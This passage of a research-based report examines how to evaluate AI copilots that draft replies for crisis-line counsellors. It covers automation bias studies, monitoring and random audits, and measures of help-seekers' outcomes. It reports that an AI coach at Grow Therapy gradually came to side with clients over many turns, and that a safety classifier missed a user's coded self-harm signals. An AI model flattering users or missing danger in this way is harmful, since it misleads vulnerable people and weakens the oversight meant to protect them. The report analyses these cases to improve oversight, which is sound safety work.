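### What experiments have found

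The closest match to a copilot comes from primary care. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with the errors. If that range applies to each error, their sensitivity, meaning the share of errors they dealt with properly, was only 25% to 35%. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

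Like counsellors, these physicians were qualified people checking messages in their own field. But the patients were imaginary, nobody was waiting for an answer, and medical errors are often factual, so a physician can look up the correct information. Mistakes in a crisis chat more often concern timing, tone or a question that wasn't asked, which may make them harder to catch. On the other hand, a counsellor who has talked with someone for half an hour knows more about the case than a physician reading a single message.

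Bengio and colleagues illustrate automation bias with a much larger experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten answers, and the first three were all correct or all wrong, depending on the worker's group. The researchers scored the other seven, four of which were wrong.

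Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected an answer. They let more wrong answers through than the other group, as Bengio and colleagues report, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject any answer, right or wrong. A copilot also makes accepting easier than rejecting, because sending a draft takes one click and rewriting it takes a minute.

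The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or altered figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only if they understood the rules on which emissions count. They spent about as long on wrong answers (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so their reading times would not have shown which errors they noticed. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else may explain the link. The three opening answers had no clear effect on what people did later, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* states that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour.

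Checking a table is very different from counselling. The workers had no relevant training and did not have to think about anyone in distress, and more than half of the scored answers were wrong, which gave them good reason to stay alert. The results by type of error are probably the most useful for counselling, because the most dangerous drafts tend to read well and only someone who understands the case can recognise them.

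In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the specialists switched from their original side of the threshold to the AI's. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

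The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the specialist was wrong from the start, so the AI could not have overturned a correct judgement in those cases. If it could have done so in only 200 assessments, the rate would be 19%. On the other hand, the rate may be too high because nobody repeated the task without the AI, and people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes cross the threshold unaided.

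The specialists made half their assessments under a ten-second countdown. There were 19 wrong reversals in each half, but their average distance from the true percentage rose from 19 points without the countdown to 28 with it. Specialists with more years of experience relied less on the AI. On average, the specialists' estimates were more accurate with the AI, but it also led some of them to make errors they would not have made alone. The same could happen in a counselling service, and an average quality score would not reveal the added errors.

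Of these participants, the pathologists were the most like professional counsellors, because they were experienced and worked with a real AI that made its own mistakes. But their task, giving a single number with a known answer, was the least like counselling. Counsellors' time pressure also comes from the number of people waiting rather than from a countdown.

Showing counsellors the reasons for each suggestion may not be enough for them to catch the tool's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

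### Grow Therapy's case for monitoring

Scult and colleagues base their case against approving every output on this vigilance research. Their human-on-the-loop framework for Grow Therapy's AI coach has three layers:

- **Preventive design.** Clinicians set limits on what the coach may do. It must not diagnose, change treatment plans or intervene in a crisis. Before release, the company tests it on simulated clients, including one who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine.
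- **Real-time monitoring.** This is the safety model that can pause a conversation and alert the therapist. For milder concerns, the system asks the client about safety and suggests resources.
- **Continuous evaluation.** This is the automated scoring, followed by clinicians' targeted and random reviews.

The third layer can reveal patterns that nobody would notice while approving one message at a time. Clinicians at Grow Therapy saw that the coach was adopting clients' point of view over many turns, and so increasingly took their side in conflicts with other people. The company shortened the conversation history available to the model, and scores for this problem improved.

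What Scult and colleagues do not report, for any of the 352,649 conversations, is a miss rate. They write that the safety system became less prone to false alarms without losing its ability to detect real concerns, but they give no figures for either. The number that comes closest is their finding that clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. This shows that the flags are informative. It does not show how many problems they catch, because that also depends on how many conversations the system flags. If it flags a fraction f of them, then

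share of problems flagged = 4f ÷ (1 + 3f)

With 5% of conversations flagged, the flags would catch 17% of the problems, and with 50% flagged they would catch 80%. Scult and colleagues do not report the share of conversations flagged. The ratio also concerns the general quality of conversations, whereas a crisis line most needs to know about missed danger.

The company's employees wrote most of the paper, so an independent count of misses would be especially valuable. Even a good result would apply only partly to counsellors who use a copilot. The coach talks to clients directly, so there is no counsellor's decision to study, and it is designed to hand over the situations that crisis lines exist for.

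A company can measure misses in a system like this. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, an AI that also talks to users directly. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model that screens conversations for the audit had flagged all six, and Ash had given all six users crisis resources. Because they found no failures in the 600, the researchers calculate that Ash fails to provide resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations.

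That limit is less reassuring than it looks, because only 1% of the conversations involved such risk. Success in six out of six cases is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. A targeted search of the conversations that the screening model had flagged found three failures, all involving self-harm. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, but the paper includes the counts that readers need to judge the result.

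### The case for approving every message in a crisis

Monitoring lets some messages through and looks for mistakes afterwards. That is reasonable if a mediocre reply means a wasted evening and the company can improve the system by next month. It is harder to defend when the next message may determine whether someone at immediate risk of overdose keeps talking, because a clinician who finds the mistake later can help future callers but not that person.

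Automated monitors also miss warning signs that depend on what people said earlier. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours in which black meant intense thoughts of self-harm or suicide and red meant being about to act. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, Ash's safety classifier did not respond. A counsellor who had heard the user explain the code would have a good chance of remembering it. Bengio and colleagues report that both general and specialised language models respond inconsistently to suicide-related prompts in simulations.

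Approval costs less on a crisis line than at Grow Therapy because the counsellor is already in the conversation, so the service does not have to hire anyone to read along. There is also some evidence that reviewing everything can remove most errors. In research that *For the record* summarises, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors were so common in those notes that reviewers knew to expect them, whereas counsellors using a good copilot will not.

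The physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues also approved every message, and most of them let the errors through. Bitterman, who studied AI drafts for patient messages, told Medical Xpress (2024) that a human in the loop is essential but not sufficient. For a crisis line, the sensible arrangement is to keep the counsellor's approval and monitor the conversations as well. Together they catch more than either would alone only if each catches some mistakes that the other misses. If counsellors miss 70% of serious mistakes and a monitor independently misses 30%, then 21% get past both. That share rises to 30% if counsellors miss everything the monitor misses.

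### Estimating misses from a random audit

To calculate the share of the tool's mistakes that counsellors miss, a service has to review a random sample of the conversations that nobody flagged. The mistakes it already knows about are not enough, and a selection of suspicious conversations would not represent the rest.

Suppose counsellors and monitoring software flag 50 conversations that turn out to contain serious errors, and leave 10,000 conversations unflagged. Supervisors read 200 of the 10,000, chosen at random, and find two with serious errors. Two in 200 is 1%, so the best estimate is that 100 of the unflagged conversations contain serious errors. The service's sensitivity is then

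50 ÷ (50 + 100) = 33%

Without the audit, the service would have known of 50 errors and might have thought it was catching them all.

An estimate based on only two errors is imprecise. The 95% interval for 2 in 200 runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%, or from 12 to 360 missed errors, so sensitivity could be anywhere between 12% and 81%. If supervisors read 2,000 conversations and found 20 errors, the estimate would still be 100 missed errors, but the interval would narrow to between 61 and 154, and sensitivity would lie between 25% and 45%. At fifteen minutes a conversation, this would take 500 hours instead of 50.

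An audit can find no errors in a sample of conversations even when the rest contain some. By the rule of three, zero errors in n conversations puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 3 ÷ n. If a service audits 200 of its 10,000 conversations and finds no errors, the other 9,800 could still have an error rate of 1.5%, or nearly 150 conversations with errors.

Supervisors can find more errors for the same effort by sampling risky conversations more heavily, provided they weight the results. If they read one in ten chats that mention self-harm and one in a hundred of the others, each error found in the first group counts as ten and each error in the second as a hundred. They should agree on what counts as a serious error before they start and, like the clinicians who audited Ash, should not know which conversations the software flagged. Supervisors also miss errors, so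 if they notice only 80% of those in the conversations they read, an estimate of 100 errors should be raised to 125.

### Planting mistakes in simulated sessions

An audit shows how many mistakes reached help-seekers, but auditors have to read a great deal to find a few examples of each kind. Researchers can learn more quickly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many counsellors catch. They should do this only in simulated sessions, because in live chats any missed errors would reach people in distress who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. If counsellors caught planted errors no better than those physicians did, at least 65 of every 100 would get through.

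The software could block a planted error when the counsellor presses "send", before it reaches the help-seeker. But the counsellor would still lose time, and a misleading draft might already have changed how they understood the case. The software also cannot block an error of omission, such as a counsellor failing to ask about suicide, because there is no message to intercept.

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal Message Management* recommends testing AI message tools in an isolated copy of the inbox, for similar reasons of patient safety. A crisis line could build a similar test system with simulated help-seekers whose true level of risk the researchers set in advance. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes ten such characters, created to test chatbots. Each has one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate,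 and they differ in how openly they disclose it. Knowing each character's risk and openness, researchers could identify every moment when a competent counsellor should have asked about risk, and count how often counsellors failed to ask.

The session should resemble a shift, with two or three chats at once and enough hours for attention to fade. Most drafts should be sound, so that researchers can measure false alarms and counsellors don't learn to distrust everything. Services could repeat these sessions as "reliance drills", Bengio and colleagues' term for periodic tests of whether staff depend too heavily on an AI. Feedback afterwards would make the drills useful as training. In laboratory searches, people miss fewer rare targets when researchers plant extra ones and give feedback, though the benefit seems largely limited to the kinds of target people have practised on.

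Counsellors who know they are in a simulation will probably read more carefully than on an ordinary night, and the planted errors will be more frequent than real ones. The share of errors they catch is therefore best treated as an upper limit. If they catch 60% of planted errors but a live audit suggests they catch 33% of real ones, the lower figure is the better guide to what help-seekers receive.

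## Which outcomes to measure for the people seeking help

Even if a counsellor catches every bad draft from the AI copilot, the help-seeker may be no better off than she would have been without it. To find out, researchers have to measure how help-seekers fare and decide when to do so. A help-seeker can easily say how she feels as the chat ends. It matters more whether she is thinking about suicide ten days later, but by then she may not reply.

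Crisis-line researchers have mostly measured short-term effects. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible services for suicidal adults, 16 of them on phone or text support. Some researchers gave people standard questionnaires before and after the conversation, some asked callers for their own account, and some had trained listeners monitor calls silently and rate the caller's state. Almost all found less distress afterwards. But the reviewers did not grade the studies' quality, and an earlier review, *Crisis Lines*, found only weak evidence that such services work.

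### When the session ends

Distress is the obvious outcome to measure, by asking people about it before and after the conversation. In *Characteristics of Youth Crisis App Users*, a study of the US app SafeUT, 53 people with suicidal thoughts rated the intensity of those thoughts at 3.75 on average before the contact and 2.25 after it.

Some of these people might have felt better anyway, as might the more hopeful clients at Grow Therapy. Spahn and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 756 chat users that compared counsellors trained in motivational interviewing, a method of drawing out a person's own reasons for change, with counsellors working as usual. Suicidal thoughts eased in both groups, with no significant difference between them, so the training would have looked effective without the comparison group.

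A copilot could also reduce distress at the end of a chat by keeping the conversation comfortable. If its drafts steered the student back to her exam, she might finish the chat calmer but less safe than if the counsellor had talked frankly with her about suicide.

Helpfulness is even easier to ask about. Crisis Text Line, the largest US provider of crisis support by text, sends texters an optional survey that asks whether the conversation was helpful. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, found that 86.5% of 85,877 respondents said yes. Among suicidal respondents, only 46.1% said they felt less suicidal, while 25.3% felt the same, 5.1% felt more suicidal and 23.5% skipped the question. Among those who answered, 60% felt less suicidal and 7% felt more suicidal. One of the seven researchers works for Crisis Text Line, which helped fund the study.

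People's ratings of a conversation are also closely linked to how they see the counsellor. Of texters who strongly agreed that their counsellor was genuinely concerned about them, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. Concern may well help people, but texters could also give both answers because they had a good general impression. A copilot that added a warm phrase to every draft might raise both scores without helping with the texter's problem.

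Working alliance is a broader measure of the relationship. It covers whether the two people agree on their goals and how to reach them, and whether they trust each other. Pham and colleagues suggest adapting a standard alliance questionnaire for chat. Help-seekers would fill it in, so it would miss those who leave before any relationship forms. A tool could also raise the score by agreeing with everything a help-seeker says, much as Grow Therapy's coach came to side with its clients.

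*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* reports interviews with 39 young adults with a history of suicidal thoughts. Participants were dissatisfied with how non-specific many of the exchanges were. A service testing a copilot could therefore assess whether the counsellor responded to what the person had written, a measure on which warm but generic drafts would score badly.

Studies can measure early departure without a survey, because the software records it. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) counted a Crisis Text Line conversation as closed if it reached a proper ending and the texter did not just stop replying. By this measure, 72% of conversations closed. But texters also stop replying because their phone battery is low, and presumably some stop because they feel better. A copilot could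 also raise the closure rate by drafting a goodbye before the texter has explained what is wrong.

Counsellors can report outcomes too, but they often can't tell how the other person feels. According to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, counsellors thought the user felt better after 56% of 4,573 contacts and were unsure about 34%. Among 259 suicidal users who answered a survey, 83% said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed. The users who answered may have been the more satisfied ones, so the gap does not prove that counsellors underestimate how much they help. In a copilot study, counsellors would also know which conversations had used the tool, and their opinion of it could affect their answers.

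### In the days and weeks after

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) report phone interviews with 437 suicidal callers to 12 US crisis centres, held on average 13 days after the call. Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped at least a little, but 40.8% had thought about killing themselves since. People can feel helped and still have suicidal thoughts, so a study that recorded only whether the call helped would miss a great deal of continuing danger.

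A study of US callers found that hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling in the weeks after a call, but intent to die did not. Intent to die at the end of the call was also the strongest predictor of later suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts. A service that can ask only one question at the end of a chat might therefore do better to ask about intent to die than about satisfaction.

The interviewers also asked how far the call had stopped people from killing themselves, and 88.1% said a little or a lot. To answer, callers had to judge what would have happened without the call, which they could not observe. It is safer to ask about suicidal thoughts since the call, including their frequency and any intent to act, and to compare callers whose counsellors had the copilot with callers whose counsellors did not. Even then, the copilot could appear to reduce suicidal thoughts if it made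 the most suicidal people less likely to answer the follow-up call.

A safety plan sets out what someone will do if suicidal thoughts return. Two-thirds of the callers remembered making one for a future crisis. They were more likely than the others to say that the call had helped a lot (76.6% against 59.0%), but the study found no clear difference between the groups in whether suicidal thoughts came back. The plans may still have worked, because they are meant to keep people safe when the thoughts return, so follow-up should ask whether people used them. A copilot could double the number of plans by pasting a standard one into every chat, even if nobody opened them again.

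Studies need to measure whether people use the referrals they receive. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to a US line for veterans in which 84% had a "favorable outcome", meaning that the problem was resolved during the call or the caller received a referral. A copilot that added a referral at the end of every conversation could push this figure close to 100%. But in another US study, which Spahn and colleagues include, only 44% of callers with a referral went on to use mental health care. The obstacles included money and callers' own attitudes. Researchers can ask people whether they attended an appointment or, with their consent, check health records, which do not depend on memory.

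A service can count repeat contacts without surveying anyone, but a second contact may mean that the first did not help or that the person trusts the service enough to return. Frequent users also differ from other users. In the Crisis Text Line survey, 10.3% of suicidal texters with more than ten conversations in the year felt more suicidal at the end, compared with 3.9% of those with only one. A copilot might reduce repeat contact by helping these people, but it would also do so if it frustrated them into giving up. Suicide attempts and deaths are the least ambiguous outcomes, but they are so rare that comparing them would take a very large sample.

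### Over a course of treatment

Therapy and some email counselling last long enough for studies to use standard symptom scales. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, clients rate how often nine problems have bothered them in the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a sign of probable depression. Because the answers cover the past two weeks, the PHQ-9 cannot measure the effect of a chat that has just ended. It also covers only depression, so the score may stay the same for a client who is much safer after escaping a violent partner.

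Services often count a client as recovered when their depression score drops from 10 or more to below 10. By that rule, a client who goes from 10 to 9 has recovered and one who goes from 24 to 12 has not. A tool that slightly helped people who scored just above the cut-off would therefore have a higher recovery rate than one that substantially helped the most depressed. Reporting the average change in score as well would reveal the difference.

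Dropout can distort both figures. *Phone-Based Text Therapy for Youth Mental Health*, a rapid review, found four trials in which symptoms improved, only one of them with random assignment. In one study, 27% of participants dropped out. Suppose 100 clients start treatment with the tool and 100 without it:

| | Started | Finished | Finished and recovered | Share of finishers | Share of starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
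| Without the tool | 100 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 40% |
| With the tool | 100 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 36% |

The tool looks ten percentage points better among people who finished, but fewer of the people who started are known to have recovered. Some people may have left early because they felt well. If clients fill in the questionnaire at every session, the service will at least have a recent score for most people who leave, and can then try to contact them for a final score.

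### When most people do not answer

Survey response rates at crisis lines are low, especially for automatic surveys. *Linguistic-Based Methods for Understanding Survey Response Vs Non-Response* (Gallo, Pisani and colleagues, 2019) examines an earlier period at Crisis Text Line and describes a rate of 15–19% as strong for this kind of survey.

| Study | When people answered | Response |
|---|---|---|
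| Gallo and colleagues, Crisis Text Line | After the chat | 15–19%, depending on the question |
| Gould and colleagues, Crisis Text Line | After the chat | 22.5% of 380,850 texters |
| Zhang and colleagues, Crisis Text Line | After the chat | 29% of conversations |
| Gould and colleagues, US Lifeline | About 13 days later | 77% agreed to a call; interviewers completed 70% of those they tried |

These figures leave out many of the people in most danger and many of those who gave up soonest. Crisis Text Line sends no survey when it has had to involve emergency services, and it gave the researchers no surveys from conversations of fewer than ten messages. The Lifeline study also left out callers who needed emergency services.

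Zhang and colleagues report that 87% of the ratings were positive, in a sample made up of the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 active counsellors. With 29% of conversations rated, 25% had a positive rating, 4% a negative one and 71% none. If every silent texter was dissatisfied, the true share of helpful conversations was 25%. If every silent texter was satisfied, it was 96%:

- lowest possible share = 0.29 × 0.87 = 0.25
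- highest possible share = 0.25 + 0.71 = 0.96

Neither extreme is likely, but the ratings alone cannot show where the true figure falls between them. The gap between the extremes equals the share of people who did not answer, so collecting ten times as many ratings at the same response rate would not narrow it.

The problem is worse when comparing conversations with and without a copilot. If both groups had these figures, the true difference could be anything from 71 points in the copilot's favour to 71 points against it. A small change in who answers the survey can also look like an effect. In an interview published by Tri States Public Radio (2020), Crisis Text Line's chief executive, Nancy Lublin, said that satisfaction had risen from 85% to 87% during 2019, and attributed part of the rise to a new policy of always asking texters about suicide. At a 29% response rate, the same rise would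 appear if seven fewer dissatisfied texters in every 1,000 conversations filled in the survey.

The software records how every conversation ended, so the 72% closure rate is a complete count, unlike the survey ratings, though it is a less exact measure of help. Studies can use closure to check the ratings. If ratings rose after a service introduced a copilot but closure fell, unhappy texters may have been leaving early and ignoring the survey.

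Researchers can try to correct for missing answers by giving more weight to respondents who resemble non-respondents. The Crisis Text Line researchers did this using 237 variables, including the time of day, the number of messages and the words texters used, and the estimates they checked barely changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the records do not show how non-respondents felt about the conversation. Zhang and colleagues also found that counsellors who received more ratings did not receive noticeably better ones. This helps when comparing counsellors, but it does not show that non-respondents were as satisfied as respondents.

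A better approach is to follow up with a random sample of the people who did not answer, making several attempts and perhaps offering a payment, such as the $50 the Lifeline researchers paid for an interview. Suppose a service reached 70% of this sample and 60% of those reached had found the conversation helpful. Applying these figures to everyone who did not answer would narrow the range from 25–96% to 55–76%, ignoring sampling error. The service would have to ask for permission to contact people again, ideally before the conversation starts, because people who leave early can't be asked at the end.

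### Quality scores as stand-ins

Because so few help-seekers answer, researchers may judge the conversation instead. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes an experiment in which 100 mental health professionals graded replies by three language models and by therapists to 100 questions from a public forum. Experts can recognise unsafe advice, but the people who asked the questions took no part in the grading. The grades therefore don't show whether a reply would have comforted them or brought out something they had not mentioned.

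A language model can score every conversation for almost nothing, as at Grow Therapy, but it may give higher scores to the fluent, sympathetic style that another language model produces when it drafts replies. Counting the help-seeker's words has a similar weakness. In a Chinese project that Spahn and colleagues include, suicidal social media users wrote fewer words about death and more about the future after talking to a counsellor, but a copilot could produce the same shift in word counts by changing the subject.

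To trust a conversation score, researchers need at least one study, and preferably several, in which a tool raised the score and help-seekers' own outcomes also improved. A correlation between high scores and good outcomes isn't enough. Suppose 60% of help-seekers feel better after chats that score 6 out of 10, and 70% after chats that score 8. If a copilot raises the average score from 6 to 8, the service might expect ten more people in every hundred to feel better. But the gain could be zero if the high-scoring chats went well because those counsellors were paying close attention, and the copilot supplies only their phrasing.

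Pham and colleagues give no reference for the Indian copilot's better results on 23 quality measures, so the results are hard to assess. If the measures all came from the same transcripts, they would be much weaker evidence than 23 separate findings, because one well-phrased reply can score highly on many of them. Quality scores are more useful for rejecting a bad version of a copilot before it is used with anyone in distress.

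### Recording harms

An average can improve while some people get worse. Spahn and colleagues describe a survey of 106 users of a Dutch online forum where suicidal people support each other. Some had come looking for suicide methods. After using the forum, 35% felt better, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse. A copilot study should report the share of people who got worse as well as the average change.

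Surveys after the chat are a poor way to find the most serious harms, so these need their own record. Clinical trials record adverse events, meaning anything harmful that happens to a participant during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. A copilot study could record the following:

| Event | Where to look for it |
|---|---|
| Suicide attempt, self-harm or death | Follow-up interviews, health and death records |
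| Emergency rescue, including one that nobody needed | The service's own records |
| More distress or stronger suicidal intent than at the start | Questions before and after the chat, follow-up interviews |
| Departure straight after a particular message | Conversation log |
| False information, such as a disconnected phone number | Random audit of sent messages |
| Private details shown to the wrong person | Complaints and privacy reports |
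| A long wait while the tool loads | Timestamps |

The last of these is easy to overlook. In the Indian survey, 8.9% of counsellors mentioned technical problems, including slow loading and blank responses. A fault that is a nuisance to the counsellor may make the person waiting feel ignored.

Some events need review before they count against the copilot. More emergency rescues could mean that the copilot puts more people in danger, that it helps counsellors recognise danger, or that it alarms them needlessly. Experienced clinicians should review each case without knowing whether the counsellor had the copilot. The service also has to look equally hard for harm in chats with and without the copilot, because managers who read only the copilot chats closely will find more harm there. Before the study starts, the service should decide which events would make it switch the copilot off.

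### Results for different groups

In the Crisis Text Line survey, texters under 14 were more likely than those aged 14 to 24 to find the conversation helpful. But among suicidal texters, the under-14s were also more likely to report feeling more suicidal at the end. If a study measured only helpfulness, the service would seem to work best for its youngest users. Among texters with a suicide plan or the means to carry it out, 9.5% felt more depressed afterwards, compared with 5.3% of those who were not suicidal.

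Differences by race were smaller. Among suicidal texters, 6.8% of Black respondents and 4.7% of white respondents felt more suicidal at the end. Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) describes the service as similarly effective across gender, race and sexual identity, based on more than 450,000 texters. That analysis still depends on who answers. In the earlier survey, texters who preferred not to give their race were less likely to find the conversation helpful, so a breakdown by race leaves out some of the least satisfied texters.

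Small groups can also produce alarming results by chance. In the Lifeline interviews, 42.9% of Asian callers said the call had helped them a lot, compared with 72.5% of white callers. But only 21 callers were Asian, so the 95% confidence interval for their figure runs from about 22% to 66%. The much larger Crisis Text Line survey found no difference in helpfulness between Asian and white texters. The services differ, though, and the Lifeline researchers suggest that discrimination during the pandemic may have contributed to the gap.

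Language deserves particular attention with a copilot, because language models work better in some languages than in others. Pham and colleagues report that the Indian copilot drafted replies in English even when clients wrote in Hindi. One counsellor welcomed this, but the study did not measure how those clients fared. An overall average would probably not show a problem in a small language group. Crisis Text Line's Spanish service accounted for about 22,000 of more than nine million conversations, or 0.2%. If a copilot failed all of those texters, the overall success rate would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. To find out whether its copilot works in Spanish, a service has to plan from the start to follow up a much larger share of its Spanish-speaking texters than of the rest.

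## What help-seekers are told, and what they believe

The same words may help less if the reader thinks a machine wrote them. Crisis lines comfort people partly because somebody has chosen to listen. A trainer interviewed in *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* (Greaves and Colucci, 2025) said that texters thank the counsellors at Shout, a British text service, for "giving up your time".

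*Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers who did not know the source found AI-assisted messages more human and empathetic than messages written by people alone. But people rate messages lower when they suspect AI was involved, whether or not they are right. Some of this research concerned apologies at work, so the size of the effect in counselling is unknown.

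Even a modest effect from suspicion could cancel out the benefit of a good tool. Suppose 60% of help-seekers feel better after an ordinary chat and 64% after one with a copilot, but only 40% feel better after either kind if they suspect a machine is involved. If 2% are suspicious without the copilot and 20% with it, then 59.6% feel better overall without it and 59.2% with it. Reviewers reading the transcripts would see the better wording but not the suspicion that offset it.

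### How often people ask

Shah and colleagues studied 75,777 conversations held between 31 May 2024 and 31 March 2025 on the Indian helpline that later gave its counsellors a copilot. Counsellors had no AI assistance in any of them. A language model searched each conversation for an explicit question such as "Are you a bot?" An ambiguous question such as "Are you real?" counted only if the context made its meaning clear.

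The model found such questions in 1,157 conversations, or 1.5%. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. These figures leave out anyone who wondered silently or left without asking. The researchers checked the model's later labels, such as how the counsellor responded, against those of human readers, but they don't report checking how many questions it missed.

Some clients may have been reacting to the helpline's opening messages, which are automated and labelled as such. The researchers also cannot rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI.

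Most of the 1,157 people who asked did not say what they would prefer. Of the 262 who expressed a view, 250 (95%) wanted a human, two wanted an AI and ten had mixed feelings. But people who prefer machines may never contact a helpline staffed by humans.

The model found no clear trigger for the question in 601 conversations. In the others, the triggers it identified most often were unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and delays. A copilot could shorten the delays, but it could make the repetition worse, since 23.2% of the counsellors surveyed by Pham and colleagues complained of repetitive drafts. Some of these counsellors thought that instant replies, perfect grammar and formal phrasing also made clients suspicious.

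Counsellors usually assured the client that they were human. In 182 conversations they returned to the client's problem without answering:

| What the client did next | After reassurance (975) | After no direct answer (182) |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 54.8% | 0% |
| Moved on | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| Kept asking | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| Ended the conversation | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Became hostile | 1.0% | 4.4% |

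Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance led to markedly better outcomes. But in 133 of the 182 conversations without a direct answer, the model had also identified unanswered questions as the trigger for suspicion, compared with 76 of the 975 with reassurance. Many of those 133 may already have been going badly, so although answering the question is still the sensible policy, the 28-percentage-point gap in departures probably exaggerates the benefit.

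A copilot makes the question harder to answer. These counsellors could truthfully write "this is not ai!", as one did, but a counsellor using a copilot would have to say something like "I'm a person, I use software that suggests wording, and I decide what to send." The Indian data cannot show whether that would reassure help-seekers.

### Measuring suspicion in both groups

Suppose a service introduces a copilot and finds that help-seekers ask about AI in 3% of chats. That looks like almost a fourfold increase compared with the Indian figure for June 2024, but hardly any increase compared with the one for March 2025. Suspicion was rising without a copilot, so a study has to measure it over the same period in conversations with and without the tool.

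Suspicion is another reason to measure the intention-to-treat effect. Seventy per cent of the counsellors interviewed by Pham and colleagues said they used the copilot less after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI. Comparing chats by actual use would therefore place some of the suspicion that the copilot caused in the group of chats without it.

Researchers can count explicit questions in every conversation log, without a survey. If the software assigned each conversation to a group separately, they would need about 4,700 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.6% to 3.6% of conversations. At the volume in Shah and colleagues' data, that would take less than six weeks.

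To detect suspicion that help-seekers don't voice, the service could ask them at the end of the chat whether they think a person, a person with AI, or an AI alone wrote the messages. Asking earlier might make them suspicious. People who left because they were suspicious will not answer, so the survey can supplement the log but not replace it.

Counsellors in the comparison group may also be using AI on their own initiative. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes interviews with Crisis Text Line volunteers, some of whom used ChatGPT to proofread or to look for ways to respond. One pasted in excerpts from real conversations, which is a privacy risk. AI use in the comparison group would also make the two groups more alike and hide part of a copilot's effect. A study should ask counsellors about such use and promise not to punish them for honest answers.

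### What help-seekers and counsellors say they want

Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*, surveyed 1,300 members of the Australian public and 553 people who had contacted Lifeline, the country's largest crisis line. They asked how strongly people would support Lifeline automatically collecting information about users to tailor its help, for instance by using AI to measure a caller's distress. About a third were opposed and a fifth in favour. Roughly half said they would be less likely to use Lifeline if it did this.

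The most common reason was that people wanted to talk to a real person. It came up 433 times among the 595 members of the public who gave reasons, and 126 times among the 200 help-seekers. Many assumed that machines would replace the counsellors, even though the question began by saying that a real person always answers. The next sentence began with "However", which may have suggested that this was about to change. Fewer people worried about privacy, and one help-seeker feared that automatic detection of distress could bring the police.

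Ma and colleagues collected their answers in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and asked about monitoring rather than drafting. People who say they would avoid a service may still use it in a crisis. Even so, many readers would probably take "we use AI" to mean that nobody is there, so any notice about a copilot has to say that a person reads and sends every message.

In May 2024, Greaves and Colucci interviewed 13 people who work or volunteer at Shout about an AI that would talk to texters by itself. The interviewees feared that it would fail people whose problems did not fit its model, that its sympathy would seem insincere, and that texters would feel they had not been good enough for a person. But some thought that people who are ashamed, or afraid of being a burden, might open up more easily to a machine. The interviewees wanted services to be open about whether a texter was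 talking to a person or an AI.

A copilot keeps a human counsellor in the conversation, but some of the worry about sincerity remains. One Indian counsellor said of the copilot's drafts, "They're still not my sentences."

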